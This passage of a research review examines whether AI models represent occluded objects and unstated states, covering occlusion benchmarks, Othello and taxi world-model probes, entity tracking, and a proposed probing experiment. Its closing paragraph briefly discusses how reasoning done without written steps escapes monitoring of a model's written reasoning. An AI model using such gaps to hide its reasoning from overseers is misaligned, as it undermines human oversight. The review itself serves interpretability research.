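The researchers take the improvement as a sign that the models are partly limited by an inability to imagine what the picture doesn't show. The improvement from the full list of positions is weak evidence for this, because a model given the list can ignore the picture and just count the items. The list would also help a model that completed the pattern perfectly but counted badly.

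Giving GPT-4o a list of the visible objects' coordinates lowered its error by 5.5 points, and adding the hidden objects' coordinates lowered it by another 6.3. This suggests that GPT-4o had trouble working out the hidden objects even when it was given the exact positions of the visible ones. The trouble may not have been visual, since extending a list of coordinates is closer to arithmetic.

Listing the visible positions adds no information to the picture, so the benefit comes from presenting them as text. *Same Content, Different Answers* (2025) found more generally that multimodal models may solve a question in one format and fail it in another. A model that miscounts from a picture may therefore still be able to continue the same pattern in text.

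### People underestimate hidden objects too

The nearly perfect human scores on CAPTURe depend on the patterns being regular. Men, Altin and Schütz (2023), in *Underestimation of the number of hidden objects*, showed people a game board with pieces scattered over it and a mesh covering part of it. If the pieces are spread evenly,

Hidden pieces = visible pieces × hidden area / visible area

With the larger mesh, 10 visible pieces implied between 10 and 11 hidden ones. The 30 participants estimated about two on average, and their estimates hardly changed with the number of visible pieces or the size of the mesh. They counted the visible pieces fairly accurately, and in a separate experiment people judged the covered area well. They evidently had the information they needed but didn't combine it. The result was similar for stars behind clouds, where an even spread is a more natural assumption.

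Another experiment used bars as occluders and varied the arrangement of the pieces. With 10 visible pieces, the expected number of hidden ones was always eight. The average estimates, calculated from the fitted lines, were about 4.8 when the visible pieces formed lines that ran behind the bars, 3.1 when they were scattered, and 2.5 when they formed lines beside the bars. So people continued the pattern to some extent, but much less than they should have.

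The participants saw each board for only 1.25 seconds, and nobody told them to assume that the pattern continued. CAPTURe's instructions do include this assumption, so a person can solve the task by multiplying rows by columns. Its human scores therefore show what people can work out, but may be weak evidence of what they perceive behind the box.

This complicates the comparison with models. If a model estimates too few hidden objects in a scattered arrangement, it may be making the same mistake as people. A model that uses the formula would do better than people, but it could calculate the number without representing any particular hidden piece. People and models can both be overconfident. Men and colleagues found that people were about as confident when a mesh covered part of the board as when they could see all of it. Pothiraj and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL could be overconfident when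 a box hid part of the pattern.

### Understanding sentences about completion

In *Bridging Perception and Language*, Watahiki, Doi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models understand how people describe amodal completion. Their benchmark, VACT, pairs a picture with two sentences about the experience of looking at it, and the model has to choose the appropriate one. For a photograph of a drinking glass, the right sentence says that the glass seems to have a back shaped like its front, though its back isn't visible. The wrong sentence either describes an unsuitable completion, such as a straw that ends in a spoon, or denies that anything continues out of sight.

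One question about a drawing of a die separates perception from knowledge unusually well. The correct answer is that the drawing looks like a cube and not a hexagon. One wrong answer is that the side opposite the 1 appears to have a 6. A standard die does have a 6 there, but people know this without perceiving it.

Between December 2024 and January 2025, the researchers tested models on 122 questions, once with the pictures and once with blank images. The table shows accuracy in percent.

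| Model | Japanese, picture | Japanese, blank | English, picture | English, blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89 | 77 | 88 | 80 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93 | 91 | 90 | 88 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 56 | 50 | 70 | 52 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-72B | 67 | 54 | 79 | 62 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-110B | 60 | 56 | 90 | 78 |

People averaged 94 percent on the Japanese version and didn't take the English one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost matched them, but it scored only 2 points lower without the picture. Its high score is therefore evidence that it can pick out which sentence about completion sounds right, but almost no evidence about what it perceived.

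LLaVA-NeXT-110B scored 30 points lower in Japanese than in English on the same pictures, so poor vision can't be the main reason for the gap. Watahiki and colleagues suggest the cause may be the verb *mieru*, which appears in every correct Japanese sentence. It literally means "can be seen", but in these sentences it means something closer to "it looks as if". A model that took it literally would reject a statement that something invisible can be seen.

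This would also explain why some models did better with blank images on certain kinds of question in Japanese. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though, the difference was about two questions out of 36 on colour and one out of 18 on empty spaces, so it may be chance. Rewriting the Japanese sentences without *mieru* would test this explanation directly.

### Models of 2026

There seem to be no published scores on O-Bench or CAPTURe for the leading models of late 2026. The scores from 2025 probably understate what current models can do. For instance, *Object Counting Across Modalities*, a survey from August 2026, reports that the best vision-language models often match or beat specialised counting systems when prompted to locate each item first. This improvement in counting addresses the part of models' error on CAPTURe that has nothing to do with occlusion. The survey also notes that models are still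 overconfident in their counts.

Specialised counters have improved too. *Counting Through Occlusion* (2025) presents a network that estimates visible and hidden objects separately, and tests it on CAPTURe's photographs without training it on them.

Newer benchmarks include harder questions. *SceneFunRI* (May 2026) tests whether models can locate objects that may be completely hidden, and notes that most earlier tests cover only partial occlusion. *TRAPSBench* (August 2026) tests models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro on questions that include 202 about occlusion with no proper answer. It concludes that the models encode that they should hold back, but their answers don't reflect this. If so, a model may answer confidently about a hidden object while still having information about its own uncertainty.

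The most recent evidence on elementary visual errors comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which isn't about occlusion. It gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. In November 2026, the five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question. The highest score by this stricter standard was 92.4 percent, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

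Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers on the exam, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. The share may not be typical of everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. But the results make it plausible that even current models sometimes misread the visible part of a scene before they try to infer what is hidden. They also suggest repeating each question about a hidden object with small changes, such as a different occluder in the same place, before treating a right answer as evidence of a stable ability.

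### Controls for right and wrong answers

The easiest control is to ask the question without the picture, as VACT does. O-Bench would benefit from this control because its annotators wrote each set of wrong descriptions by altering the right one. If each wrong description changes a different detail, the right one has the most in common with the others, and a model could pick it out without the picture. The question about the sign with the wheelchair symbol avoids this problem because its options include every combination of two features, but other questions may not.

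A high score without the picture doesn't prove that a model ignores the picture when it has one. Swapping the picture for one that should change the answer would be more informative than removing it. In the car example, the second photograph could show a three-wheeled car with a bush in the same place. A model that answered "four" both times would be relying on general knowledge.

Testing a model again without the occluder helps to explain its wrong answers. If it also miscounts a truck's tyres in the original photograph, its error with the occluder is weak evidence about completion. CAPTURe includes this control, which showed that the black box added only 1.41 points to GPT-4o's error on photographs. O-Bench's images come from photographs that show the hidden parts, so researchers could ask the same questions about the originals.

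Another useful control is to remove the hidden object itself. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models sometimes reported objects that researchers had removed from a picture. A model with this tendency could name a hidden object correctly just because such objects usually appear in that kind of scene.

Irregular patterns can serve as a control to show whether a model is continuing the pattern at all. Pothiraj and colleagues left them out because nobody can work out exactly how many coins a box hides in a random pile, but a control doesn't need an exact answer. The lines of game pieces used by Men and colleagues would work well, since the lines run either behind the bars or beside them while the number of visible pieces and the size of the bars stay the same. A model that gives the same estimate for both arrangements isn't using the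 pattern. If its estimate is higher when the lines run behind the bars, it is using the pattern in some way, but it may only be raising its count. Asking it to mark where each hidden piece should be would test whether it can also place the pieces.

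## From occluded objects to unobserved states in language models

Texts also leave parts of a scene undescribed. If a character in a story puts a coin in a box and carries the box upstairs, readers know that the coin is upstairs without being told. A language model that gets this right may be keeping track of the coin, or it may be using a shortcut. The clearest evidence on this question comes from small networks trained on artificial worlds, where researchers know the true state at every step.

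### Reading an Othello board from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the current colour of each disc.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in Othello games. They trained it only on lists of moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares where players can place a disc, and never gave it the rules or the board. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games.

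The network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time after training on random games, 5.17 percent after training on championship games and 93.29 percent without training. To test whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained a copy on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

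They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 53 percent of the time. In the best layer of the network trained on random games, a small neural-network probe was wrong 1.7 percent of the time, compared with at least 25 percent for an untrained network. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 percent of the time, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

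Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. Suppose a feature is +1 if a square holds a disc of the player about to move and −1 if it holds an opponent's disc. A black disc then gives +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. These values roughly cancel over a game, so a linear probe for "black" can't use the feature. Linear probes reached 99.6 percent accuracy with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with 75 percent with colour labels.

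### Changing the board inside the network

To test whether Othello-GPT uses this board, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. They edited the activations at the latest move, in a middle layer and every layer after it, because later layers could otherwise restore the original board from activations that the edit hadn't touched. If the edited board had N legal moves, they took the network's N most likely moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

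The edited network made an average of 0.12 errors per position. Without the edit, its predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors against the changed board. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. The network can't have memorised the legal moves for those boards from its training games.

Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a simpler edit:

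x′ = x + αd

where x is the activations, d is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α sets the strength. Changing a disc's owner this way left 0.10 errors, and erasing a disc left 0.02. Together these experiments are strong evidence for a world model in the narrow sense, because the network's predictions depend on an internal state that stands for the board. The result isn't peculiar to one network either. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout from all of them.

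### Good directions from a bad map

On its own, predicting legal moves is weak evidence for a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold up to 1,000. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board would make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

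They therefore proposed two stricter tests. In the compression test, two sequences lead to the same state, so a model should accept the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the sequences lead to different states. If a continuation is legal in only one of those states, the model should accept it only after the sequence that leads to that state. They applied these tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. A perfect model would score 1 in every column of the table.

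| Training rides | Top next turn is legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with varied street lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. Even the network trained on random walks produced a map with streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across the city. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors by a network with an accurate map wouldn't explain the result.

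The networks trained on shortest routes also coped badly with detours. One gave a valid route 99 percent of the time, but this fell to about two thirds when the researchers replaced 1 percent of its turns with other legal ones. The network trained on random walks still succeeded 74 percent of the time when they replaced three quarters of its turns. Similarly, the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on both tests, while the version trained on championship games did poorly.

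### A correct map used unreliably

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a largely correct map inside the network trained on random walks. They represented each intersection by the network's average activations there minus the average over all intersections. In one layer, these representations identified the taxi's position with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections.

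They also edited the taxi's location in the network's activations. They chose two intersections that were each one move from the destination, but in different directions. With the taxi at the first, they subtracted that intersection's pattern from the activations and added the second's. The network then output the right move for the second intersection in 93 percent of 200 scenes. It did so in 8 percent when they used the patterns of random intersections, and in none without an edit.

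Beckmann and colleagues attribute the network's mistakes to errors in tracking its position on this map. The patterns for 4,516 intersections overlap in a small part of the activation space. On long rides far from the destination, which were rare in training, the signal for the current position weakens and the pattern for another intersection can become stronger. For all 146 pairs of routes they checked from the compression test, the activations identified the correct shared intersection, including 94 pairs that failed the test.

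This shows that an incoherent map drawn from a network's outputs doesn't prove that its internal map is incoherent. But poor localisation may not explain all the failures. When the researchers continually strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of rides without illegal moves rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent. Success with detours rose only from 63.1 to 71.9 percent, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69, so most of the shortfall on those two tests remained.

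The defence also doesn't apply to the networks trained on shortest routes. Only 13 to 17 percent of intersections passed the same 90 percent threshold in those networks, although the networks represented the direction of the destination and used it to choose turns. Representing that direction and some common turns may be enough for ordinary rides, which would explain why these networks find short routes but fail after a detour.

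### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network draws on a world model when it learns something new. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search instead returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, such as cos(cos(2.19m₁)).

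Force may be an unfair target. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the positions may reveal the planet's acceleration but not the force on it. This can't be the whole explanation, because three of the five formulas don't depend on distance.

The network may also have learned a different but coherent model. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that transformers given a long series of positions learn to fit ellipses, as Kepler did, while those given only the last two positions learn something closer to Newton's mechanics. Two positions are enough to estimate a velocity, which together with the force determines the next position. This study used a simpler version of the orbit data, but it shows why failing to find one world model doesn't rule out another.

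For Othello, Vafa and colleagues assigned a random label, 0 or 1, to each board position, fine-tuned networks on small samples of labelled games, and measured

Respecting state = share of equal answers for games that reach the same board

Distinguishing state = 1 − share of equal answers for games that reach different boards

On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer that had learned to play Othello scored 0.70 and 0.62. A copy without that training, given only the labelled games, scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game had made the network worse at telling boards apart. The trained network tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike.

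This doesn't contradict the editing experiments. Othello-GPT can use a detailed board to choose moves, while fine-tuning on a new task builds on a simpler summary of that board. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the taxi network, where intersections with the same legal moves have similar patterns. That network also has an accurate map, and the grouping makes its errors less harmful because when it confuses two intersections, a move that is legal at one is often legal at the other.

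### Keeping track of objects in stories

Language models trained on ordinary text can follow objects through short stories. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) wrote story templates in which characters move up to four objects between up to four places, and asked where one of the objects ended up. The 48 human participants had 40 seconds to read each story. They averaged 75 percent when they wrote the answer and 79 percent when they chose from options. Models with 410 million parameters already matched people, and Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with about 70 billion, were almost always right.

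The models did about as well when nonsense words or unlikely objects replaced the usual ones, so their answers didn't depend on information about where objects normally go. But the sentence describing an object's last move probably names its final location, so a rule that returns the last place mentioned with the object could answer many of the questions without tracking anything else.

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined how models get such answers. Their texts first list the contents of seven boxes, then give instructions to put objects in, take them out or move them between boxes. The model then has to complete a final sentence that begins, for example, "Box 1 contains the".

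The researchers probed CodeLlama-13B at the last word for the location of every object the text had mentioned. Accuracy stayed below 30 percent, with chance at about 12 percent. Simpler probes for whether an object was in the box named in the final sentence reached nearly 90 percent, with chance at about 50 percent. The model therefore seems to collect information about one box when that box is queried, instead of maintaining a record of all seven.

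The way it handles removal is even less like a world model. An instruction to remove the jar from Box 2 adds a kind of "removed" tag to the word "jar", which makes the model less likely to name a jar in any box. The original test couldn't reveal this because no two boxes contained the same kind of object. Tang and colleagues predicted three situations in which the tag would cause mistakes. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object.

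| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text says to remove a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both hold a pill, and the text says to remove the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The text says to remove a peach and then put it in another box | 62% | 1% |

The first situation is a little unfair, since a reader might also wonder whether the instruction named the wrong box. The second is clearer, because removing one pill shouldn't affect the other. When the researchers erased the tag in CodeLlama-13B, the missing object returned in up to 66 and 73 percent of the failures in these two situations, but in only 24 percent in the third. The larger model made fewer mistakes throughout, and both models are well behind the best of late 2026, so these error rates are weak evidence about current systems. The experiment still clearly demonstrates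 how a model can pass a tracking test by using a rule that ignores which box an object was in.

### Exact boards and uncertain surfaces

The moves of an Othello game determine the board completely, while the visible part of a scene usually leaves several possibilities for the hidden part. If H measures the uncertainty that remains about one thing given another,

H(board | moves) = 0

H(hidden surface | visible scene) > 0

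Othello, the taxi rides and the box stories therefore test whether a network can work out the consequences of fixed rules. None of them shows what a network does when the evidence is incomplete, as it normally is for the hidden parts of a scene.

The difference also affects how to interpret a probe's score. A perfect probe on a perfect Othello network would be right every time. When the visible scene leaves two shapes equally likely, no probe can do better than 50 percent on average, and a good internal state would represent both shapes. A low score could then reflect ambiguity in the scene rather than a missing representation.

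Some occlusion tests resemble Othello more closely. A ball that rolls behind a wall at constant speed has a predictable position, unless something behind the wall stops it.

### A proposed test with a coin in a box

The following design is a proposal, not a published experiment. It adapts the minimal pairs and controls from the V-JEPA 2 study to text. Each story starts in the same way: "In the kitchen, Ada puts a coin and a button in a wooden box." It ends with "She closes the box and carries it to the attic." The middle sentence determines what happens to the coin:

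- **Coin stays:** "She looks at the coin, then moves the button to the table."
- **Coin removed:** "She looks at the button, then moves the coin to the table."
- **Coin never mentioned:** A ring replaces the coin throughout the story.
- **Different coin removed:** The coin stays in the box, but Ada takes another coin out of a jar.

The first two stories contain exactly the same words, so counting words can't distinguish them. In the first, the coin ends up in the attic even though no sentence mentions the two together. A rule that returns the last place named in a sentence with the coin would give the table. The removed version tests whether the model predicts a coin merely because the story mentioned one. The never-mentioned version measures how readily the model predicts coins in boxes by default, and the last version would reveal a general "removed" tag like the one in CodeLlama.

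A linear probe would estimate

P(coin in box) = σ(w·x + b)

from the activations x at the end of the story, before any question, where w and b are learned and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. Researchers would train it on different stories that state outright what a box contains, then test it on the paired stories. This makes it harder for the probe to learn the answer from the wording of the pairs. They would repeat the test after a question about the box, and use an untrained model, random labels and the model's own answers as baselines. Extra stories in which Ada takes out both things, or neither, would show whether the probe is really reading the button's location.

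For the intervention, they would calculate

d = average x when the coin stays − average x when Ada removes it

using equal numbers of stories with the button in and out of the box. They would then add d to the activations in the removed version and ask where the coin is, what someone opening the box will find, and whether a metal detector would beep over it. They would also ask where the box and the button are, because those answers shouldn't change. Adding random directions of the same length would show how much any disturbance affects the answers.

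| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The probe finds a coin in both the staying and removed versions, but not in the never-mentioned one | Against: the activations record that the story mentioned a coin, not where it is |
| Removing the other coin makes the model doubt that the box holds one | Against: the model suppresses the word "coin" without keeping track of which coin Ada moved |
| The probe separates the pair, but the edit changes no answers | Inconclusive: the model may not use this information, or may have another source for it |
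| The edit makes the word "coin" more likely but doesn't affect the metal detector | Weakly against: the edit may only favour a word |
| The edit changes all three answers about the coin and leaves the box and button alone | For: several answers depend on one state that stands for the coin's location |

The probe might separate the pair only after the model is asked a question, as in the experiments by Tang and colleagues. This would be evidence against a running record of the scene, but not against a world model in the narrow sense, because the model could still build a representation of the coin's location and base its answers on it.

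A further version would add uncertainty, which Othello lacks. Ada takes either the coin or the button out of the box without looking and puts it in her pocket, so the coin is equally likely to be in the box or the pocket. The model's probability that the coin is in the box should start near 0.5. If Ada later finds the button in her pocket, that probability should rise to nearly 1, and if she finds the coin, it should fall to nearly 0. A model could give 0.5 at first because it had lost track of the coin, but the later changes would show that it had used the new evidence to infer what was in the closed box.

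### Obstacles in larger models

Researchers running this test know in advance to look for a coin. When a model is doing ordinary work, they may not know which hidden features of the situation matter or how the model represents them. Even with Othello, where researchers knew the whole board, the first linear probes failed because they were trained to predict each disc's colour instead of its owner.

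Some newer tools don't require researchers to choose a variable beforehand. The Jacobian lens, for example, reads out concepts that a language model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they call the result preliminary. A tool that reads activations as words may still miss features that have no convenient word, such as the exact shape of a hidden surface.

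Large models may also reach the same answer in several ways. Nanda and colleagues found a hint of this in Othello-GPT. From about the middle of a game, the network sometimes computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. This became more common towards the end, perhaps because simpler rules work when few squares are empty. Editing the board still changed the predictions in late positions, so the network was still using it. In the coin story, a model could bypass an edited state and use the sentence in which Ada moved the coin. Researchers would need to edit several layers and words together before concluding that the state doesn't matter.

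Another problem is that models may have learned the usual answers from similar tests, since stories about objects moved between containers are common in psychology. Drożdż and Heilbron generated new stories and used invented words, which prevents a model from recalling an exact text but not from recognising the type of puzzle. Varying the events, including rare cases where a familiar rule gives the wrong answer, would help more than changing names and objects.

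Researchers could avoid some of these problems if they had a complete explanation of how a large model works, but they are far from having one. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. This has proved difficult, and in December 2026 the team described a shift towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

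Lindsey's reasons also make tests of unstated information more urgent. Researchers can often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. If a model infers where the coin is without stating it, researchers can detect the inference only from its activations or later behaviour.
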